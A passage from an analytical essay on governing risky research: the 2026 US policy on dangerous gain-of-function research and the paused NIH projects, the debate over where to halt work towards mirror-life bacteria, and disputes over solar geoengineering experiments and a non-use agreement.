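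The remaining option is to define the research by its expected outcome, such as a virus that spreads more easily. This comes closest to what people fear, and it works for any organism or technique. But somebody has to predict the outcome, so it misses experiments whose dangers nobody foresees. It can also catch routine work. Biologists often give harmless laboratory bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance as a marker, and they adapt human viruses to mice to test treatments. A ban on creating drug resistance or changing a virus's host would stop both if officials read it literally.

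A definition based on outcomes therefore needs a test of how serious the result would be, and that test can also be wrong. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* criticises an earlier American framework for covering only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected, so it might not have counted as highly virulent. But a virus that infects a quarter of the world's eight billion people and kills 0.5% of those infected would kill ten million (computed).

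Most real rules combine these methods. The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 covered an experiment only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed outcome. Requiring both reduced false alarms, but the policies could miss a dangerous experiment that didn't meet both conditions.

### Executive Order 14292 and the paused projects

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. It suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and ordered officials to write a new policy. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* told all NIH grantees to look for such research in their own projects and work out how to halt it safely. In June, NIH said it would end its support for DGOF research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend other projects.

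The choice of which projects to suspend depended heavily on the definition. The NIH asked its infectious disease institute, NIAID, to identify everything that might be DGOF research. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID's staff compiled this list but then removed projects they judged not to be DGOF research. The NIH called this inappropriate, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list.

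Memoli's instruction fits the executive order, which suspended both potential and confirmed DGOF research. But it led the NIH to stop projects that its own specialists had judged to be outside the definition.

*Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* reported the suspensions in 2025. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, then counted more than 40 suspended awards, more than the early press reports had found. At least 22 of them were on tuberculosis. The group added that Memoli had written to the White House about another 172 awards that the NIH might suspend.

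The figure of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, comes from Reardon's *Science* article *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), adds that the NIH later paused at least a few more studies. The two counts agree closely, but neither comes from a published government list.

The choice of tuberculosis surprised scientists. The disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few of them regard it as a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

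### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

The policy carries the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. The U.S. Government defines DGOF research by two tests, and an experiment has to meet both. The research must be work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules;
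- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

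The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a disease that spreads out of control and fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly, and a loss of trade in an important farm product. The harm can also come from information, so a published method could meet this test even if no microbe escaped.

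The listed outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 and 2014 policies, but a match, which used to lead to a review, can now make research ineligible for federal funding. The list is no longer limited to 15 agents and applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. The clause on immunity no longer exempts work with a medical or agricultural justification.

Because the 2026 policy drops the list of agents, it can cover work on mousepox, which was not on the list. The definition also includes research that "achieves" a result without aiming for it. A federally funded team that made an unexpected discovery, as the Australian team did, would therefore be doing DGOF research from that moment if the consequences could be serious enough. Mousepox does not infect people, so whether they were serious enough would probably depend on whether the published method could help someone alter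 a human virus.

The second test is necessary because without it the policy would forbid putting resistance genes into harmless bacteria. But the policy sets no probability threshold for "could result". Almost any work on a human pathogen could do serious harm if enough went wrong, but a strict reader might count only work with a realistic route from the laboratory to an epidemic.

A footnote makes the definition even harder to apply. It says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and that people should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. An official may therefore have to weigh benefits and risks just to decide whether an experiment is forbidden, which removes much of a ban's simplicity.

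### The line between prohibited and "potential" research

The policy combines the ban with a review system. It classifies research as "potential DGOF research" if it "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes and could have serious consequences. Such research remains eligible for federal money if reviewers conclude that it isn't DGOF research. The table condenses the policy's summary of its categories.

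| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Allowed after an independent review to ensure that it is not DGOF |
| Any life-sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

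The line between the top two rows depends on likelihood. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome makes the research DGOF. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for either phrase. If scientists thought an experiment had a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible, one university could reasonably call it prohibited and another could send it for review.

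Mondaq calls the distinction critical and advises institutions to have defensible procedures for making it. That is sensible legal advice, but a committee that follows a careful procedure must still decide for itself whether 10% is substantial.

The virologist's project probably belongs in the potential category, because altering her bat coronaviruses could change which hosts they infect. She expects no added danger, but the definition refers to what experts in general would expect. This is better than relying on one applicant's judgment, though the experts may share her optimism.

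Reviewers who judge projects one at a time can also miss a larger combined risk. Suppose they decide that a 5% chance of producing a listed outcome is not substantial. If 20 independent projects each have that chance, the probability that at least one produces such an outcome is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

Before a potential DGOF project can be funded, the researcher and her institution must assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. But the policy also says that the plan is not for performing "DGOF or potential DGOF research", which seems to contradict the rule that potential DGOF research can be funded. This probably means that researchers have to redesign a doubtful project until the danger is no longer a realistic prospect. If so, the middle category is mostly for projects that have yet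 to be changed or refused.

### The independent review body

Each institution proposing potential DGOF research must set up a review committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest in the work. It must also appoint an official to certify its applications. A single review body above these committees will serve all federal agencies. Its members will come from fields that include microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. Their names will be public, and the body will report each year on its recommendations.

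This arrangement answers some of the criticisms of earlier reviews. Intelligence agencies will be able to tell the body what they know about possible misuse, information that university reviewers lack. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer mark their own homework, according to Huxiu. That is only partly true, because the funding agencies establish the body, and its recommendation, normally made within 90 days, informs the agency's decision.

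The body also depends on other people to identify the projects it should see. The researcher states in writing whether her proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research, her institution confirms the statement, and the funder checks it. Under the 2017 framework, a similar process sent only a handful of projects to the health department's reviewers. The new body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is neither, so it can find some missed cases, but a wrong statement would still have at least a three-in-four chance of avoiding an audit that year.

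Agency heads can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The policy does not describe the faster review as permission to fund DGOF research, but officials will be under strong pressure to treat it that way in an epidemic.

Researchers must keep checking whether a funded project has become DGOF research. If it may have, the researcher has to stop at once and tell her institution and funder within 24 hours. She can be penalised for failing to recognise an unexpected DGOF result as well as for hiding one. Requiring people to stop is a good way to handle unexpected results, but punishing an honest failure to recognise one may make researchers avoid experiments with uncertain outcomes.

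### Foreign research, penalties and exclusions

For foreign research, the policy mostly defines what is forbidden by where the work is done and who does it. No federal life-sciences money may go to research in a country of concern. Officials had 120 days to list the countries, institutions and people affected, and researchers in China are among those who lose funding, according to Huxiu. The rule is easy to apply once the lists exist, but it would block a harmless study of crop yields as well as a study of bird flu.

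The rule for other countries is less strict than its supporters have suggested. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes it as a prohibition on high-risk work where oversight is inadequate, but the policy allows agencies to fund such work after assessing the threat and whether the institution can supervise it properly.

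The penalties are similar to those in the DNA screening policy of November 2026, and include the loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to liability under the False Claims Act, as Mondaq notes.

The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. It also does not cover work done purely on a computer, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. The ordinary tests apply if someone proposes to build the design in a laboratory. The government presumably reasoned that a design does no harm until somebody makes it, but this fits poorly with its decision to count dangerous information as a possible harm. The White House's science office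 will convene a group to monitor AI and computational biology.

The policy does not forbid privately funded research. If a company paid a federally funded university to repeat the ferret experiments, the university would have to report the work to its main federal funder every year. The government would encourage the university to stop but could not use this policy to order it to. A company with no federal money would not have to report such work. So far the government has only asked a working group to explore ways to close that gap.

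### Three projects under the definition

A federally funded repeat of the ferret experiments is the clearest case of prohibited research. Because the researchers would be seeking to increase transmissibility and alter the host range, the fourth and fifth outcomes on the list, nobody would need to decide whether the risk was substantial. The policy's example of a serious consequence is the uncontrolled spread of a disease. The researchers could still appeal to the footnote on countermeasures, but knowing which mutations to watch for in birds is far from having a vaccine. Wain-Hobson also reads the policy as forbidding this work.

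Research on antibodies that uses no pathogen is clearly allowed. The definition covers only "research with a biological agent", and an agent must be capable of causing disease or some other harm. An antibody taken from a recovered patient is not an agent. If the laboratory later grew a live virus to see whether it could escape the antibody, the second or third outcome might apply, and the research might no longer be allowed. The NIH nevertheless paused some antibody studies under the executive order, so a cautious official may still stop a project that the definition does not cover.

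A hypothetical project to learn how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug would produce resistant bacteria. This meets the third outcome, since the drug is a useful treatment. The dispute is over whether the consequences could be serious. If the bacteria remained vulnerable to all the older drugs, doctors could treat an infected worker and the disease would spread slowly, which is a strong argument that the project does not meet the second test. The footnote also favours the project, because doctors need to know how resistance arises to prevent it.

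But if the laboratory started with a strain that already resisted most drugs, an escape could leave doctors with few treatments, and experts could reasonably call that version prohibited. Either a ban on tuberculosis research or a blanket exemption for it would misclassify one of the two versions. This is the best argument for judging the outcome instead of the organism, and it is also an argument for asking specialists to make that judgement, as NIAID staff tried to do.

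### How scientists received the policy

Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. He also asked scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, whether or not it is classed as high-risk.

Wain-Hobson called the policy radical and welcomed it. He thinks researchers should bear the main responsibility because they know the science best and can anticipate what their experiments will do. He also approves of a category for doubtful cases, since no list could cover everything biologists might try.

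The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which represents many of the scientists affected, objected that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports ASM's warning that stopping that work would make the country less able to deal with infectious disease. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, but he saw some good in the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards. The signatories of an earlier letter, organised by ASM to protest against the suspended grants, argued that the research already received a high level of scrutiny.

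Wain-Hobson dismisses the complaint about breadth as nonsense because a 2004 report had already identified seven similar categories. That shows the outcomes are familiar, but not that they are narrow enough for a ban. A broad category does little damage if it only triggers a review, but much more if it stops the work.

Wain-Hobson makes a better argument when he asks the critics to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came from dangerous gain-of-function research, as opposed to the harmless kind. Two of them, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, had written in the *Baltimore Sun* that knowing how genetic changes affect microbes is essential to detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could cause pandemics, and had warned that expertise disappears when laboratories close. Wain-Hobson is right that the value of the whole field cannot justify its riskiest experiments. But he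 assumes that officials can tell dangerous research from harmless research, and the list of paused projects gives some reason to doubt it.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University went further than ASM, telling Reardon she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on all infectious disease research. Wain-Hobson replies that the NIH has no reason to want that. Nobody has produced evidence of such an intention, but vague rules can discourage research even when they aren't meant to. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* made this argument about an earlier set of proposals, predicting that scientists and institutions would be overcautious and avoid too much work.

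The penalties make that response rational. Suppose a university receives $100 million a year in federal life-sciences money, and its lawyers think that one borderline project has a 1% chance of leading to a five-year ban. The expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so the university might sensibly turn down a grant worth less than that, even if the project would probably have passed the review. These numbers are illustrative, and a real penalty could be much smaller. But the university would bear the penalty for a violation, while most of the benefits of the research would go to other people.

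Gronvall's other objection, reported by Huxiu, is that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. This objection is harder to answer. Wain-Hobson's confidence that researchers can anticipate outcomes is hard to reconcile with the mousepox case. The duty to stop and report covers surprises that researchers notice, but it cannot improve their predictions.

Some specialists in infection control doubted that another committee was necessary. One of them, Brenna Doran, asked which gap it would fill, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The EcoHealth grant may show one such gap, because the funder alone decided that the project did not need the health department's review.

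Marc Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he has spent years asking for stricter controls. He told Reardon that the ways officials might implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he had cautiously supported the executive order, while other experts were already calling its wording vague. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the 2024 policy, which the new one replaced, an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than earlier guidance.

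The same text could lead to both of the failures he describes. An agency that wanted to fund a risky virus study could call the study's risk less than substantial, emphasise its value for vaccines and send it to review as potential DGOF research. An agency that feared criticism could treat every change in drug resistance as a danger to society. The definition leaves so much to judgement that the people applying it will largely decide how strict the ban is.

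### The missing guidance

Agencies were supposed to reduce this uncertainty by issuing guidance, but even the deadline is unclear. One part of the policy gives them 120 days and another gives them 180, which would end on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027 if counted from the date on the policy. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) counts the 120 days from the policy's release, which would move the earlier deadline to 25 November.

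No news of the guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although an agency may have published it without attracting attention. There was therefore still no public answer on what makes a risk "substantial" or how far a possible vaccine or drug can offset it. The NIH's draft biosafety rules of August 2026 are a separate proposal and answer neither question.

The delay matters most to researchers whose work has already stopped. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements, and the new review body must also be in place first. Even if NIH had met the November deadline and a laboratory had submitted its plan the same day, a 90-day review would have lasted until mid-February 2027, about 20 months after NIH announced the suspensions.

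## Deciding before the technology exists: mirror life and solar geoengineering

The American rules on dangerous gain-of-function research came after laboratories had been doing such work for years, so officials had to halt grants that scientists already held. With mirror life and solar geoengineering, the argument over restraint has begun before anyone has taken the dangerous step. Nobody has made a living organism out of mirror-image molecules, and nobody has deliberately cooled the planet by a measurable amount. Deciding early has an advantage, because few people yet have careers or money at stake. But the decision has to rest on predictions, since there is no record of accidents.

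### Mirror-image molecules and mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are "left-handed", and the sugars in DNA and RNA are "right-handed". A molecule of the wrong hand usually doesn't fit the molecules it has to work with. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to her left glove, which won't fit her right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot metabolise it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

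Chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules, and some are useful. The body's enzymes do not easily break them down, so drugs made from them can last longer. The Institut Pasteur, a French research centre, says two drugs already on sale, degarelix and difelikefalin, consist essentially of mirror amino acids.

Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from such molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once, but a laboratory might. Some researchers are making longer strands of mirror DNA and larger mirror proteins, while others are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry about the combined progress in these two fields, since someone could eventually use both sets of methods to build a mirror bacterium.

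### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a 299-page technical report (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk. Some had aimed in the long term to create them. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

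A mirror bacterium would first need food. Many of the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. A mirror version would do the same. Genetic engineers could also enable it to use ordinary glucose.

A mirror bacterium would then have to survive inside a host. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system, and that they do not reliably trigger antibodies. If the defences of people, animals and plants all fail in this way, the bacterium might infect a great many species, because it would not need special adaptations for each one.

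Outside its hosts, a mirror bacterium would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it. Adamala and colleagues therefore fear that it could spread like an invasive species and evolve along the way, and they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse quote the technical report's warning that mirror organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction.

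Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that only a laboratory supplies. Adamala and colleagues reply that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that once a safe version existed, removing the safeguard would be comparatively easy. Other laboratories could copy the method and leave the safeguard out. This argument covers misuse as well as accidents, whereas the scientists at Asilomar did not try to address misuse.

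The main practical reason to build a mirror bacterium would be to produce mirror-image drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) suggests that better chemical methods could meet this need without it. If so, a ban on making the organism would give up very little and might prevent enormous harm. If the hazard is real, few kinds of research are better suited to a ban, based on the earlier comparison with case-by-case review.

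### Scientific doubts about the hazard

The difference in handedness that hides a mirror bacterium from its host's immune system could also make it less harmful. The bacterium might be unable to invade the host's cells, according to Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of an expert meeting held by Britain's chief scientific adviser in January 2025. Nobody knows whether this would outweigh its ability to evade the immune system, but it would mainly matter for bacteria that live inside cells. According to the same notes, a mirror bacterium could do harm just by growing in the body and using up oxygen, nutrients and space, much as a cancer does.

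Other doubts concern particular steps in the argument. David Bikard, a synthetic biologist at the Institut Pasteur, says current data suggest that a mirror bacterium could survive in our environment, but that the environment might also be toxic to it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some researchers question how well it would hide from the immune system. The immune system partly relies on sugar chains to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and the handedness of these chains varies among species.

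Experts also disagree about treatment. Participants at the British meeting thought that some current antibiotics would work. WHO expects that only a few would, and Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest the same. The answer would matter greatly to patients, but it hardly affects the ecological argument, because treating whole ecosystems such as forests with antibiotics isn't feasible.

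The danger is also distant. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away, Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and the estimate in the British notes is at least decades. John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute, points out that no laboratory has made a mirror version of the fluid inside cells or a synthetic ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". These are good reasons not to rush, but forbidding the dangerous step is also least disruptive when nobody can yet take it.

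Researchers can test much of the hazard argument without making the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The Institut Pasteur suggests placing ordinary bacteria in an artificial mirror environment, where the mismatch between organism and surroundings would be the same. The bird flu researchers had no such option. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed questions that can be studied this way, and its biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that the immune system's response should be studied next.

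Safe experiments may settle less than their supporters hope. Bad results could confirm the danger, but reassuring results on separate molecules would not establish how a whole organism behaves in a forest or an ocean. The British notes say that many risks will remain unknown unless mirror life is created. A few scientists have suggested making mirror organisms to study them. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, answers that this would turn a hypothetical risk into a real one. If he is right, the "compelling evidence" needed to lift the ban may be impossible to obtain, and the seemingly conditional ban would in practice be permanent. A permanent ban on the organism itself seems acceptable, because so little depends on having it, but a permanent ban on the useful research that leads up to it would be much harder to accept.

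### Where to stop

There is wide agreement against the last step, creating a mirror organism. At a conference at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025, scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should do it and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. People disagree about the earlier steps because each has other uses.

Researchers who make mirror molecules have the most to lose from an early limit. The British meeting warned that useful work on drugs and materials could cease if governments banned all research labelled mirror life. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Zhu, who is trying to build a mirror ribosome, has suggested that mirror enzymes might break down plastics. His *Nature* comment, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), calls for an urgent effort to bridge the opposing views. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company,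 is quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* as saying "we should not restrict research too early".

Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They do not want any new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, or on most research into synthetic cells. Two of the signatories, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, later wrote with three ethicists and philosophers in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* that the warning left it unclear where the line falls. They worry that some readers will think everything short of the final step is allowed, while others will think nothing is, since all biochemistry contributes some relevant knowledge.

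They propose five possible barriers. The table combines the more practical ones with the other proposals, starting with the earliest.

| Where to stop | Who has proposed it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Devaraj and colleagues, as a point to reassess | Stopping here would block useful research on normal proteins |
| Making mirror DNA above a certain length | Government Office for Science, as an example | Long strands may be useful for storing data |
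| Building a mirror ribosome | Devaraj and colleagues, as the prohibited step for now | It could also make mirror drugs |
| Making a full set of mirror genes or proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Someone must judge when a set is sufficient |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane | Devaraj and colleagues, as a later barrier | Little work would remain before a living cell |
| Creating a mirror organism | Nearly everyone in the debate | Earlier work may have made this step easy |

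Devaraj and colleagues look for a line that is easy to recognise and that people have a reason to respect. They compare it with the line in human gene editing between changes that affect only the patient and changes that descendants inherit. A rule that allowed editing only for "serious" diseases would be weaker, because people disagree about what is serious. The mirror ribosome meets both criteria well, because a mirror cell could not live without one and a scientist who had built one would know it.

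A ban on the ribosome has a drawback, however. According to the British notes, chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in large amounts, and this is a key motive for wanting a mirror organism. A ribosome working in a test tube might supply those molecules without any organism. Allowing it would weaken that motive but make mirror life easier to create. Fady would rather nobody built one, but he told Ireland that he could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. That condition helps only if it can be enforced, so the ribosome seems the right place to pause, at least until chemists know whether they can scale up production another way.

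A limit on complete sets of genes has a different weakness, because two laboratories could each make half a genome without exceeding it, much as a buyer might split an order for synthetic DNA. Adamala and colleagues suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of mirror DNA's building blocks. Presumably few customers order these, so suppliers would face far fewer false alarms than they do with ordinary DNA.

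### The rules on mirror life so far

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, who planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Chinese and European agencies also funded related projects. Scientists have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and signatories of the 2024 warning told Ireland they did not believe anyone was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

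Restraint so far depends mostly on funding conditions and persuasion. By February 2026 several American funders had said that they would not support attempts to create mirror life, but Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The July 2026 American policy forbids the creation of mirror organisms, but only for people with federal funding. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even the simplest rule, which would prohibit research that leads directly to mirror life.

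Withholding funds may work for now because creating mirror life would take large investments and many years. It will work less well as the methods become cheaper. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that falling costs could let a wider range of people try, and proposes a global forum to define red lines before that happens. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), a workshop co-hosted by two American universities drew more than 125 people and concentrated on how governance should develop alongside the science. The US National Academies also held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

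*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, is the most ambitious plan. It proposes that the United States work with China and other scientific powers from the start and share risk assessments openly, because a pact among allies alone might provoke a race. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, RAND rejects the usual approach of adjusting rules as problems appear because there would be few reliable warning signs, and containment might already be impossible once someone first succeeded. RAND also wants work on treaties and laws to start now, since both take years.

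That is a sound reason to start early, but it leaves open how much to regulate. Gérard Escher of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a foundation that studies emerging technologies, argued in its *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for clear, narrow red lines instead of a global framework that tries to foresee every danger. States could probably agree soonest on a ban on the organism alone, and they could negotiate over the ribosome afterwards. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, is preparing proposals on where to set limits, according to its page *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of the group's four chairs heads a Chinese research institute.

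### How solar geoengineering works and who could start it

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, roughly 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into a haze of tiny sulphate droplets. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released more than 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

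The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. They would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to acidify. They could also change rainfall and slow the recovery of the ozone layer. The method still attracts interest because it would work quickly and because published estimates put the early cost at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford.

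Bostrom and colleagues use this method to illustrate the unilateralist's curse between nations. In their example, any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could release the droplets. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead. The average global temperature falls by almost 1°C.

The example captures the central worry, but real countries would differ in their interests as well as their estimates. A cooler climate might help one country's harvests and weaken another's monsoon. A government could act because the result suited it, and pooling estimates would not remove that disagreement. But a country would need years of flights to produce a large effect, and other governments would notice and have time to object, which they would not have if a virus escaped.

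### A non-use agreement or small experiments

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann called for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments on their territory, grant patents on it, or use it if someone else developed it. They would also oppose efforts in international bodies to make it a policy option. Ordinary climate research could continue. Hundreds of academics have since signed the call.

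Its supporters argue that no existing institution could fairly decide how much to cool the planet, and that poorer countries would have little influence over the decision. They also fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. These objections apply even if the method works perfectly, so no experiment could resolve them.

Other scholars would permit small outdoor tests. In 2013 Edward Parson and David Keith proposed two thresholds. Experiments below the lower one could proceed under ordinary environmental rules, and governments would declare a moratorium on those above the much higher one. The parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity had taken a similar approach in 2010, asking countries to refrain from geoengineering that might affect biodiversity but exempting small scientific studies. That decision is not legally binding, and the United States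 has never joined the convention.

A threshold makes sense if the worry is physical harm. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon. Pinatubo released several billion times that mass (computed), so the experiment could not have affected the climate. The case for such tests is that a government facing a climate emergency might otherwise use the method without understanding its side effects. But a threshold does not address fears about where the research will lead, which is probably why reassurances about size have rarely satisfied people who have those fears.

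### What happened to the experiments

Opponents have stopped several experiments that would have done little or no physical harm. British researchers planned to spray water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose, but cancelled the test in 2012 amid concerns over a patent application and the lack of rules for such work. Harvard's first balloon flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

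The next month, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were studying a different method, which would brighten clouds over the ocean. The city halted the work, and in June its council voted against letting it resume, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

Private companies have consulted fewer people. In 2022 Luke Iseman, who co-founded the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. The Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Make Sunsets continued its launches in the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Another company, Stardust Solutions, is developing its own reflective particles. In October 2025 it announced $60 million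 in new investment, bringing its total funding to about $75 million.

That is roughly the size of the largest public programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which announced £56.8 million for 21 projects in May 2025. The programme covers several methods, including thickening Arctic sea ice. Some projects planned small outdoor experiments, and the programme requires environmental assessments and consultation before any outdoor test. By contrast, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 outlawed releasing any amount of a substance to change the weather or the amount of sunlight.

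Efforts to restrain research have so far mostly affected researchers who announced their plans and invited comment. This is no reason to stop consulting people, but it makes the number of cancelled experiments a poor measure of how well the field is controlled. Scientists learn very little from a balloon launched without permission, whereas the cancelled studies would at least have produced published results.

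### What the two fields need from a restraint

A narrow ban suits mirror life better than solar geoengineering because the dangerous step is easier to separate from useful research. That step is making a mirror organism that can reproduce, and useful mirror molecules do not reproduce. Solar geoengineering has no such boundary. A two-kilogram test and a planet-wide programme may use the same particles and similar equipment, so negotiators would have to choose a threshold between them, and someone could always argue for a slightly higher one.

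Mirror life and solar geoengineering seem to need different kinds of agreement because they differ in how many actors could pursue them. Only a few well-funded laboratories could make serious progress towards a mirror bacterium today, so their funders can restrain most of them. But one success anywhere might be irreversible, which is why RAND wants a strategy that covers everyone able to try. Many states could start solar geoengineering, and a small company can already do it on a trivial scale, but changing the climate takes a sustained programme that others could see. An agreement on solar geoengineering could therefore prevent the harm even if some tiny releases went ahead, while an agreement on mirror life would have to stop even one organism from being made.

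Society would also lose very different things under the two bans. It would lose little by forbidding mirror organisms if chemists can make the same drugs another way. By forbidding solar geoengineering for good, it might lose a way to limit heat that could kill many people if countries fail to cut their emissions in time. Nobody knows whether geoengineering would work well enough to be worth having. That uncertainty is a reason to keep a decision on its use under review, and it makes a permanent ban on research much harder to defend than a halt on deployment.

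### Pressure to continue

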